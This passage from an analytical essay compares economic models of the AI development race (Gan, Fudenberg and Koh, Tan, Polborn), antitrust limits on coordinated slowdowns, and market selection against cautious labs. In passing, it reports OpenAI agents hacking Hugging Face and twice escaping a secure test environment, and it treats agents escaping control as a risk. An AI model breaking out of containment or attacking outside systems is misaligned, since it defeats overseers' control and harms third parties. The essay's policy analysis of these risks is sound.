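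No value of *κ* would lead labs to settle at 50% if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The reason is different in the second case. At a 10% chance, a month of delay is worth only 0.63% at racing speed, less than the 0.75% a lab requires even with no prize for speed, so labs would go faster than the assumed pace without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median chance of catastrophe at 5–10%, although a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

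The 69-month figure also warrants some scepticism. Under the common rule, labs nearly stop capability research but still reach the end of the takeoff because their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it would grow nearly 3,000-fold, and it is hard to see who would pay for that while the models barely improved. A rule that can delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year may be more practical, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

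The model leaves out customers' payments and everyone outside the labs. Counting the people a catastrophe would kill would strengthen the case for going slowly, but counting patients waiting for new medicines would weaken it.

### The ignored hazard and the contest

Unlike labs under a common rule, racing labs ignore the danger they impose on one another and compete for the prize. The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to each of these two differences depends on which one is removed first.

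Ending the contest, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Making each lab count all the hazard it adds then lowers it to 6%. In this order, ending the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points of reduction, or 91%. In the opposite order, making labs count the hazard cuts the risk from 75% to 33%, and ending the contest then lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

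The order matters because the ignored hazard multiplies the effect of the other factors. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a benefit before it will slow down. This raises the required value of a month from 2.75% to 8.25% with the contest running, but only from 0.25% to 0.75% without it. Neither the contest nor the ignored hazard alone would produce anything close to the assumed speed.

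The split also shifts if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the difference falls to 44%. A charge such as Trout's fee could therefore lower the risk substantially even if the race for leadership continued. In the baseline, a fee that covered only the harm to other labs would cut the risk by more than half.

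### One careful lab, and audits without a speed limit

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its rivals slow down from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A joint pledge wouldn't last. At the slow pace another month is worth 0.25%, but a lab that can break the pledge wants 8.3%, so each would speed up again.

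Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about a single firm's example. In their model, as UChicago Harris (2026) describes it, rivals respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down themselves, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a lab is worth without it. If the prize is relatively large, rivals slow down a little when one lab does, and if it is small they speed up. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary, where a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. Anthropic's hope of leading by example therefore depends on the relative size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

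Audits have a different weakness, which is that labs can respond to them by speeding up. Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, as very strict auditors might require, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. But safer research makes each month of delay less valuable, so the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would bring the risk down to 4%. If auditors instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the labs had sped up. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

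The model probably overstates the labs' reaction in the 25% case. A lab that puts 75% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety has none left for customers. The lab loses nothing by this in the model, which doesn't count sales during the takeoff. But a real company with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments could hardly stop selling its product, so audits might do more good than the model suggests.

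### Whether more competitors make it worse

Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs. With two labs, the required value of a month is 5.0%, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. That chance rises to 75% with three labs and 81% with four, when the takeoff lasts less than 15 months. Each extra lab adds a rival to overtake and reduces the share of the hazard that every other lab takes into account.

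Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises, so breaking up an industry makes it more dangerous even if its total size stays fixed. In Gan's model, the industry grows with each added lab because every lab brings its own computing power.

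They also find that above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so dropping out wouldn't protect it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and build it anyway. It also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds their rivals relieves their own pressure to race.

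The critical number of developers also matters for policy on computing power. In a market with fewer developers than that, giving each one more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe, because some of the extra goes to safety, but in a market with more, it raises the risk. A government that restricted access to chips could therefore make a market with few developers more dangerous.

An earlier paper by one of the three economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches nearly the opposite result about the number of competitors. Polborn finds that risk is highest with two competitors and that adding more makes everyone more careful. Each player decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger against rivals, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that wipes out everyone. If players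 value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and a system 10% stronger than its only rival wins about 95% of the time, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

Extra players help because each has less to gain by pushing further. A player with nine rivals is still unlikely to win with a slightly stronger system, but a catastrophe would be just as fatal to it. These outcomes are also the best the players can hope for. If one player drops every restraint, the others gain nothing by holding back, so it is always possible that all of them will do the same.

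The models differ mainly in how much danger one lab adds when it speeds up alone. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone, and it faces the full effect of its own decision however many others there are. In Gan's baseline, each lab contributes an equal part of a fixed total, so that part shrinks as labs join. When Gan instead holds each lab's contribution fixed, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then eases, much as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five, because more labs mean more places where something can go wrong.

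If the danger is a single threshold that the most advanced model might cross, Polborn's assumption seems better. If any lab's agents could escape control or help a terrorist, adding up the labs' separate risks makes more sense, and a crowded industry looks worse. The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest that at least part of the danger comes from these separate risks. Neither model is very reassuring about today's market, which has few enough labs for the players in Polborn's model to be reckless and already has more than the three labs in Gan's.

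Merging the developers would end the race between them, and Armstrong et al. recommend encouraging mergers. With a single lab, Gan's condition for delay becomes the same as under a common rule. But a monopolist would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders, and it could charge customers more.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that the race would also end if every lab published its capability findings at once. All labs would then work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. Because each lab's research would move the whole industry forward, a lab that sped up would bring on its own share of the profits and of the danger in equal proportion. Labs would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to.

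Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, became much more pessimistic about openness in 2017. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he worries that sharing source code and scientific results would bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrived. A lab with a year's lead can use some of that time for safety, but one whose rivals have all its code can't take any precaution that would delay it. The same problem arises in the earlier race model. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, so labs that are nearly level take almost no precautions.

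The disagreement depends on whether a lab can keep any of its research to itself. Gan's labs are exactly level and cannot pull ahead, so they gain nothing from speed. If a lab could keep one good idea to itself for three months, it would have a three-month lead, and the race would start again between rivals who were now very close. Gan accepts that real labs release their work late and keep some research private, and that foreign competitors could use whatever they publish.

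Openness could also slow research by making it less profitable, although Bostrom notes that some reasons to invest would remain, such as attracting researchers who want to publish. A government that wanted a slower race might welcome this, but it would have to stop firms from hiding their best results, which they would most want to keep secret. Bostrom is more favourable to sharing safety methods, which lets a rival become more careful without necessarily helping it catch up.

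## Whether a shared danger makes rivals hold back

An AI catastrophe could ruin the companies racing to build the technology and kill the people who run them. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A defender of the firms can argue that people who believe this have a selfish reason to be careful, even if no court makes them pay damages, and that each knows the others have the same reason.

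In most of the race models, a catastrophe would harm every firm, and the firms race anyway. But in several of them, including the one by Armstrong and his co-authors, each firm chooses its level of caution only once. Real companies can slow down, watch what their rivals do, and speed up again if nobody follows.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable AI stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time, with a yearly rate *λ* (the hazard), and would permanently end both firms' profits.

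At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate *α*, while its rival's development lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at *α − β*. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, profits grow at only *g(α − β)*, but nobody runs any risk.

The comparison is simplest when the hazard is the same however far AI has passed the threshold. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits. To a firm that now earns $1 a year, pacing forever is worth

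*1/[r − g(α − β)]*,

and racing forever is worth

*1/[r − (α − β) + λ]*.

The hazard has the same effect as heavier discounting, because the firm may not survive to collect later profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*.

If *g* is 0.5 and racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, pacing would halve that growth to 5%. The firms would accept losing those 5 percentage points only to escape a hazard of at least 5% a year.

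A leading firm loses more by pacing if its rival will never slow down. It gives up growth of its own while the rival's growth continues unchanged, a loss of *(1 − g)α*. With *α* at 20% and *β* at 10%, that is 10 percentage points a year. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

| Hazard per year | Stable outcomes | Chance of catastrophe within ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|
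| 3% | Racing only | 26% |
| 7% | Racing or pacing | 50% |
| 12% | Pacing only | 70% |

At 7%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. A firm level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival's AI passes the threshold anyway. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has similarly said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". At 12%, a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

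A firm may lose little by testing whether its rival will stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't stop, and goes back to racing. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A firm with a larger lead would have more to lose.

The further AI gets past the threshold, the less willing firms are to pause, because the AI stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 7% and a discount rate of 15%, the firms in this example would wait up to about 20 months for that. If catching up would take longer, they would prefer to keep racing. This is worrying because the industry may already be past the threshold.

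### Whose losses the firms count

Below the 5% cutoff, a binding contract to pace would make both firms poorer, so even perfectly coordinated firms would choose to race. They would race at a hazard of 3%, which means a 26% chance of catastrophe within a decade. If firms discount the future heavily enough, racing together also gives them the highest combined profit of any arrangement. The only loss from a disaster in this model is the firms' own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses.

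Those losses could make a large difference. Suppose the two firms are worth $1 trillion each and a disaster would cost everyone, including them, $20 trillion. The total is ten times the firms' combined loss, so if the damage grows along with the firms, pacing would become worthwhile for society at a hazard of about 0.5% a year. At any hazard between 0.5% and 5%, the firms would race and the public would want them to pace. This estimate leaves out the public's gains from faster AI, which would narrow the gap.

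The shared-fate objection is somewhat stronger because founders would lose more than money. If a founder in full control minded dying in a catastrophe as much as losing the company, the cutoff would fall from 5% to 2.5%. But many catastrophes would spare the founders, and some would spare the companies too. If a disaster killed a great many people but destroyed only a fifth of the firms' value, the cutoff would rise to 25% a year. Self-interest therefore protects the public best against extinction and much less well against an engineered pandemic or a very expensive cyberattack.

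It is hard to say which region today's developers are in. The 5% median that AI experts gave for an extinction-level event is about 0.5% a year if the danger is spread over a decade, and at that level the firms in the example would only race. Gan's scenario, with a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months, comes to about 60% a year, which would put them well inside the pacing region. The 10% growth rate is also made up, and probably low. If racing doubled profits every year, the first cutoff would be about 35%. The model assumes that growth never slows, and profits couldn't keep doubling forever, but a booming industry should clearly be less willing to slow down than a mature one.

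### A loss that cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that a danger shared equally by everyone restrains nobody. Two players, which Tan imagines as states, are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I* and has a probability *π* of getting a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each player *D*. If the loser of the race gets nothing, deploying first is worth

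*πV − (1 − π)D − I*,

and letting the rival deploy is worth

*−(1 − π)D*.

The difference is *πV − I*. The disaster appears in both expressions and cancels out, so its size has no effect on the choice.

For example, suppose the prize is $1 trillion, the cost is $500 billion, the chance of success is 90%, and a disaster would cause each player a loss of $20 trillion. Deploying first means an expected loss of $1.6 trillion, and holding back means an expected loss of $2 trillion, so the player deploys. If the disaster were twice as bad, the expected losses would be $3.6 trillion and $4 trillion, and deploying first would still be better by $400 billion.

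The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the player waits. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect the peace to hold, so more destructive weapons make it more reluctant to attack. If waiting kept the world safe from AI in the same way, the player in the example would face an expected loss of $1.6 trillion from deploying and no loss from waiting, and would wait.

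Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so a slowdown by one may lead to a slowdown by both. Each of Tan's players is like a firm tied with a rival that always races, but both firms racing is only one of the two stable outcomes in the middle region. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is also stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks the model describes the choice before a race begins, and that the AI race has already begun.

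That answer isn't very persuasive for companies, which make a new decision with every model they train. Tan also assumes that AI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, so persuading a rival to wait even a few months would reduce the danger to both. The cancellation leaves out this benefit because it compares the two choices at a single moment. Tan's argument would be much stronger near the end of a race, if one release could settle who controls the technology.

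The argument does show that a penalty would matter if only the deployer paid it, because it wouldn't cancel out. In the example, charging the deployer an extra $4 trillion after a disaster would eliminate the advantage of going first, though no developer could pay that much. Guaranteeing the loser 22% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan suggests doing this with a "windfall clause", a commitment to share the profits from AGI.

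Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters that stop short of extinction, won't slow the race. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of three rival developers voiced support. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because a developer can endorse a slowdown without slowing down.

### When the least worried firm sets the pace

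Firms that share a danger may still disagree about how large it is. Suppose the true hazard is 7%, so both firms in the earlier example would gain from pacing, but one thinks it is 8% and the other 3%. The second firm expects to do better by racing. Once it races, the first can't make anyone safer by holding back, so it races as well.

Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens, even if the group's average judgement is sound. If each firm has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the hazard badly enough to prefer racing, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two firms and 67% with five.

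Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors aren't fully independent. Sharing test results would bring their estimates closer together and weaken the curse. But a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may find it easier to believe that its next model is safe. The most optimistic firm could also be right, in which case a rule that let the most worried firm stop everyone would delay useful technology for nothing.

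Tan describes how taking the danger seriously can also lead a developer to deploy first. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. If a disaster would do $20 trillion of harm, the developer expects to prevent $1 trillion of harm by deploying first. That exceeds the $500 billion cost, so it would deploy even if the AI had no commercial value. This incentive, which Tan calls a "saviour premium", grows with the size of the disaster the developer fears. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong. Tan treats the premium as a form of the unilateralist's curse, although the mistake here is overconfidence in oneself rather than optimism about AI.

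### Hidden models and broken promises

A firm can respond only to what it can see, and the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between developing an AI and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices, and keep it even if the rival starts racing in response.

In the running example, with a discount rate of 15%, pacing at a hazard of 5.1% breaks down if the lag is longer than about two and a half months. At a hazard of 5.5%, the firms can tolerate a lag of about a year, and at 7%, nearly five years. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the hazard is above the 10% cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing with any lag.

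This version of the model assumes an AI is harmless until its developer deploys it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a secret race could cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knew the race was happening. That risk should also make cheating a little less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having embedded evaluators track unreleased models, and they name METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators. They could measure computing power fairly easily, but a better training method can raise capability without using more of it.

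The firms would also need a response to violations. In the middle region of the model, both pace until one races, and then both race forever. This threat works in the model because the firms never misread the evidence. A real evaluator might mistake a lucky result for a deliberate decision to race, and a permanent race would be a terrible response to an honest error. Racing for a few months and then slowing down again would be more forgiving but would deter less. Tan also sees a danger late in the race, when monitoring could show a lagging player that its rival is about to deploy and prompt the lagging player to rush out an unsafe system first.

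### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A contract between developers could set the pace, the inspections and the penalties, but it might be illegal under antitrust law. American courts generally treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal without a detailed inquiry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that courts might treat a joint pause in development as a limit on output. It considers a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause too, until they have adequate precautions. The scheme raises little antitrust concern if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under only public pressure, but a contract requiring them all to pause would be harder to defend.

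Rivals who agree to hold back for the sake of safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was unsafe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) quotes the Court's description of that defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws.

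Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the chief executives agreed to a slowdown by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement, since competitors can lawfully reach the same decision separately. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. OpenAI did so a week later, when it paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment,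 according to Fortune.

The essay had already called for the government to address this problem with a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Officials have been hostile to the idea. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

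The suspicion is reasonable because a joint delay can also protect profits from existing models. Fudenberg and Koh rule out this motive by assuming that both firms earn more when both advance.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters telling companies in advance whether the government would challenge a plan. One doubted that, after the engineers' case, the agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is more optimistic. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

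Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't require a contract. Each firm watches the other and holds back as long as the other does, which looks much more like the separate decisions that the plaintiffs accept. But the firms would have to know about each other's unreleased models, and exchanging that information is legally risky. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies in April about information-sharing and collaboration. A law that required developers to disclose their internal capabilities, or that set the pace itself, would avoid this problem, because companies obeying a statute haven't made an agreement with one another.

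## Market selection against cautious developers

In the race models, developers cut their precautions because they fear losing. Market selection can operate even if no developer cuts precautions. Suppose every developer keeps its original safety standards, but the less careful ones grow faster. After a few years they will have most of the money, customers and computing power, so most of the leading models will come from them. If every chief executive sincerely vowed to resist commercial pressure, the racing might end, but the less careful developers would still outgrow the others.

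### Survival of the profitable

The argument comes from an old dispute about whether firms maximise profits, given that their managers often know too little to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists can often predict how an industry will change without assuming that anyone in it maximises anything, because the firms that survive are the ones that make money, whatever they intended.

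Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with good planning. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed course. Alchian applied the same reasoning to employers who say they never adjust their workforce when wages rise. Even if this is true, firms that happen to employ fewer workers will have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the average firm will employ fewer people. Similarly, an AI executive could truthfully say that competition never affects the company's safety decisions, and the industry could still become less careful.

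Under Alchian's test, a firm survives if it makes positive profits and does better than its actual rivals. It does not need to make the largest possible profits, so a careful developer could survive while earning less than it might have. The usual reading, which Econlib gives, is stricter in holding that the survivors are firms that came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design". A developer that is still losing money cannot meet the profit test, so its survival depends on whether its investors will keep funding it.

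Selection also depends on past results, and a tail risk rarely shows up in those. A developer that runs a 1% chance of catastrophe every year has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. During that time, investors and customers will treat it much like a safe company. By contrast, an airline that neglected maintenance would probably have enough accidents to drive its passengers away. And if an AI catastrophe ruined the whole industry, the careful firms would fail along with the careless one.

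Imitation can spread the problem. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful companies had in common, whether or not it had caused their success. If the leading developer tested its models for two weeks instead of two months, others might treat two weeks as the professional standard.

### What caution costs

Frontier developers need a lot of outside money, and slower growth makes it more expensive to raise. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to *估值暴跌3.5万亿，Anthropic错过上市最佳时机？* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Quarterly growth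 had slowed from more than 140% to 45%, and some investors responded by discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion. At the lower valuation, Anthropic would have to sell 4% of itself to raise $60 billion, rather than 3%. The article doesn't attribute the slowdown to caution, but slower growth would presumably worry investors whatever its cause.

Investors don't always object to caution. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One reason may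 be that the company wanted the time partly to protect its models from theft, which also protects shareholders' investment. Investors might react less favorably to a delay that didn't benefit them.

A developer can also lose customers during a delay, because it has to keep selling an older product. If a six-week delay pushed back Anthropic's entire growth by six weeks, and revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, the company would earn about 16% less at any given time than without the delay. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, since its existing models would keep attracting new customers.

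Promotion inside a firm can have a similar effect. Managers get credit for launching a product early, but usually not for preventing a disaster, because nobody sees the disaster that was avoided. Suppose 100 managers each skip a test, with a 1% chance each of causing a serious accident. On average, 99 of them will cause no accident and will have launched sooner than their careful colleagues. A company that promotes people on their results will then fill its senior ranks with people who skip tests, even if its directors would object if they knew.

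There is little public evidence about promotion at AI companies, but hospitals offer a parallel. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) cites research by Arnould and colleagues on non-profit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones. The non-profits began to give financial results more weight when setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them, and donors responded by giving less.

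Finally, caution takes computing power that a developer could otherwise use for customers or more capable models. Gan's race model compared labs that put 5% of their computing power into safety research with labs that put in 25%. The more careful lab has 75% left for everything else, about a fifth less than the other lab's 95%. If growth is proportional to the remaining computing power and the less careful lab grows by 130% a year, the careful one will grow by about 103%.

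### A small handicap over several years

Suppose these two labs start out level. After *t* years, the cautious one has a share of their combined size equal to

*1/(1 + 1.15<sup>t</sup>)*,

because its rival gains 15% on it every year (2.3 ÷ 2 = 1.15). The cautious lab's share is 40% after three years and 33% after five.

By then the cautious lab has grown to 32 times its original size, so hardly anyone would call it a failure, but its rival has grown to 64 times. If computing power grew in line with the labs, the share of their combined computing power spent on safety would have fallen from 15% to under 12%, although neither lab had changed its policy. Together they would be doing about 37 times as much safety research as at the start, with 48 times as much computing power.

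So far, being ahead hasn't helped either lab stay ahead. It could if the leader's models helped build their successors, or if large customers settled on one supplier. Suppose that from the fourth year on, whichever lab is larger grows by an extra 30 percentage points a year.

| Case | Cautious lab's share after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading brings no advantage | 40% | 33% | 20% |
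| Leading brings an advantage | 40% | 28% | 9% |
| The same, but the cautious lab copies its rival's policy after year 3 | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| The same, but the cautious lab starts out twice as large | 57% | 57% | 57% |

A cautious lab that gave up its caution after three years would keep its 40% if the leader had no advantage, but with that advantage in place, the lab keeps losing ground even though it has become as careless as its rival. A cautious lab that is still ahead when the advantage begins can stay ahead without giving up any of its caution.

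If leading brings a lasting advantage, a careful developer would want to get ahead early and be cautious afterwards. Anthropic seems to believe that the advantage lasts. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The danger of postponing caution is that the developer has to compete hardest just as the technology is becoming more powerful, and may never find the right moment to slow down.

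### How firms behave when rivals cut corners

The growth example assumes that caution is a handicap. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) explains why it might be. If one shoe factory hires children, it can charge less. Its competitors' profits fall, and their owners become less willing to give up income to behave ethically. This combines racing with selection, because some owners start hiring children too and those who refuse risk going out of business.

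Shleifer's example of technology companies in the dot-com bubble is closer to AI. Many young companies paid their bills by selling new shares, and those that exaggerated their earnings could get a higher price for them. Investors would eventually be disappointed, but an honest company might not survive "long enough for reality to intervene". Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and they will then pay more for ethical behaviour. That may be true of child labour, which a country can reduce over several decades, but it is less reassuring for a technology that could cause irreversible harm before then.

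*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) measured the mechanism that Shleifer only illustrates, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 inspection stations in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution mostly harms other people, so a station can please its customers by being lenient. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by about 0.07 percentage points. This amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

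The effect is small, but the details suggest that competition caused it. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also had a clear effect on the results of older cars, which mechanics could manipulate more easily, but little effect on those of newer ones. New stations responded most strongly to competition, and 40% of them stopped doing inspections within a year. Stations with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which is how selection would work against an honest inspector.

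Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile. When a new competitor entered a local market, existing stations' pass rate for older cars rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions tests alone rose from 90% to 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars as before. Nearby air-quality monitors recorded about 20% more pollution.

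The increase was largest where a monopoly ended. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had plenty of competition. If AI development works similarly, another competitor might make little difference now, because the first few have already caused most of the harm. The comparison is limited because drivers can tell right away whether a station is lenient, whereas most AI customers can't tell how thoroughly a developer tested for catastrophic risks.

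Experiments on competition and morality have produced weaker results. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran the tests on 18,123 people. On average, competition lowered moral behaviour by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would place the average person who was competing at about the 47th percentile of those who weren't. Results also varied across designs more than chance would explain. If the designs' true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

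This is good evidence against the idea that competition reliably corrupts people. It is much weaker evidence about selection, because the experiments measured how competition changed people's choices, not which kinds of people came to run larger companies. Even if competition had no effect on anyone's morals, the less careful lab in the growth example would still grow faster.

### When competition leaves ethics alone

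Dewatripont and Tirole show that even intense competition need not lower ethical standards. In their model, a supplier chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct *a*. Better conduct costs the supplier *c(a)* per unit and costs the customer *φ(a)* in inconvenience, but is worth *W(a)* to outsiders, and the supplier gives their benefit a weight of *α*. Customers respond to the full price *P*, which is the price they pay plus the inconvenience. In the simplest version, the supplier maximises

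*[P − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)] × D(P)*,

where *D(P)* is the number of units sold. Competition changes *P* and *D*, but whatever they are, the best choice of *a* is the one that maximises *αW(a) − φ(a) − c(a)*. Fierce competition makes it easier to lose customers, but it also makes each customer less profitable, and the two effects cancel out.

For example, suppose a product costs $90 to make, and customers would pay $3 to avoid a precaution that the supplier values at $4 because it protects outsiders. The supplier can add the precaution, cut its price by $3 to keep its customers, and consider itself $1 better off per unit. This is true whether competition has set the price at $150 or $95. But if the price is $92, the supplier would have to charge $89 and lose money on every unit, so it would need backers willing to cover the losses.

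Intense competition affects the most ethical suppliers first. Dewatripont and Tirole find that if customers prefer less ethical conduct and competition is extremely intense, every supplier ends up with the standards of the least ethical for-profit firm. A single for-profit entrant can cause this in a market that had only non-profits. Competition also lowers standards when prices are fixed, as they were for New York's emissions tests, because leniency is then one of the few ways to win customers.

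The encouraging result applies when a precaution's cost rises in proportion to sales. The cost of many AI precautions, such as safety research, is closer to fixed. If a safety test costs $100 million, a developer with 100 million customers spends $1 per customer, and one with 10 million spends $10. If both value the protection at $4 per customer, only the larger developer will run the test. The harm from a catastrophe also needn't rise with sales, since a terrorist needs access to only one copy of a model. The result therefore applies better to everyday problems, such as wrong answers, than to catastrophic risk.

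### The excuse that someone else would do it

People who do something harmful for money often say that if they refused, somebody else would do it. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the "replacement logic". It assumes that the supplier has scruples, cares about the consequences of its actions, and would lose customers to less scrupulous rivals if it acted on its scruples. If these assumptions hold and a rival would step in, refusing may achieve nothing.

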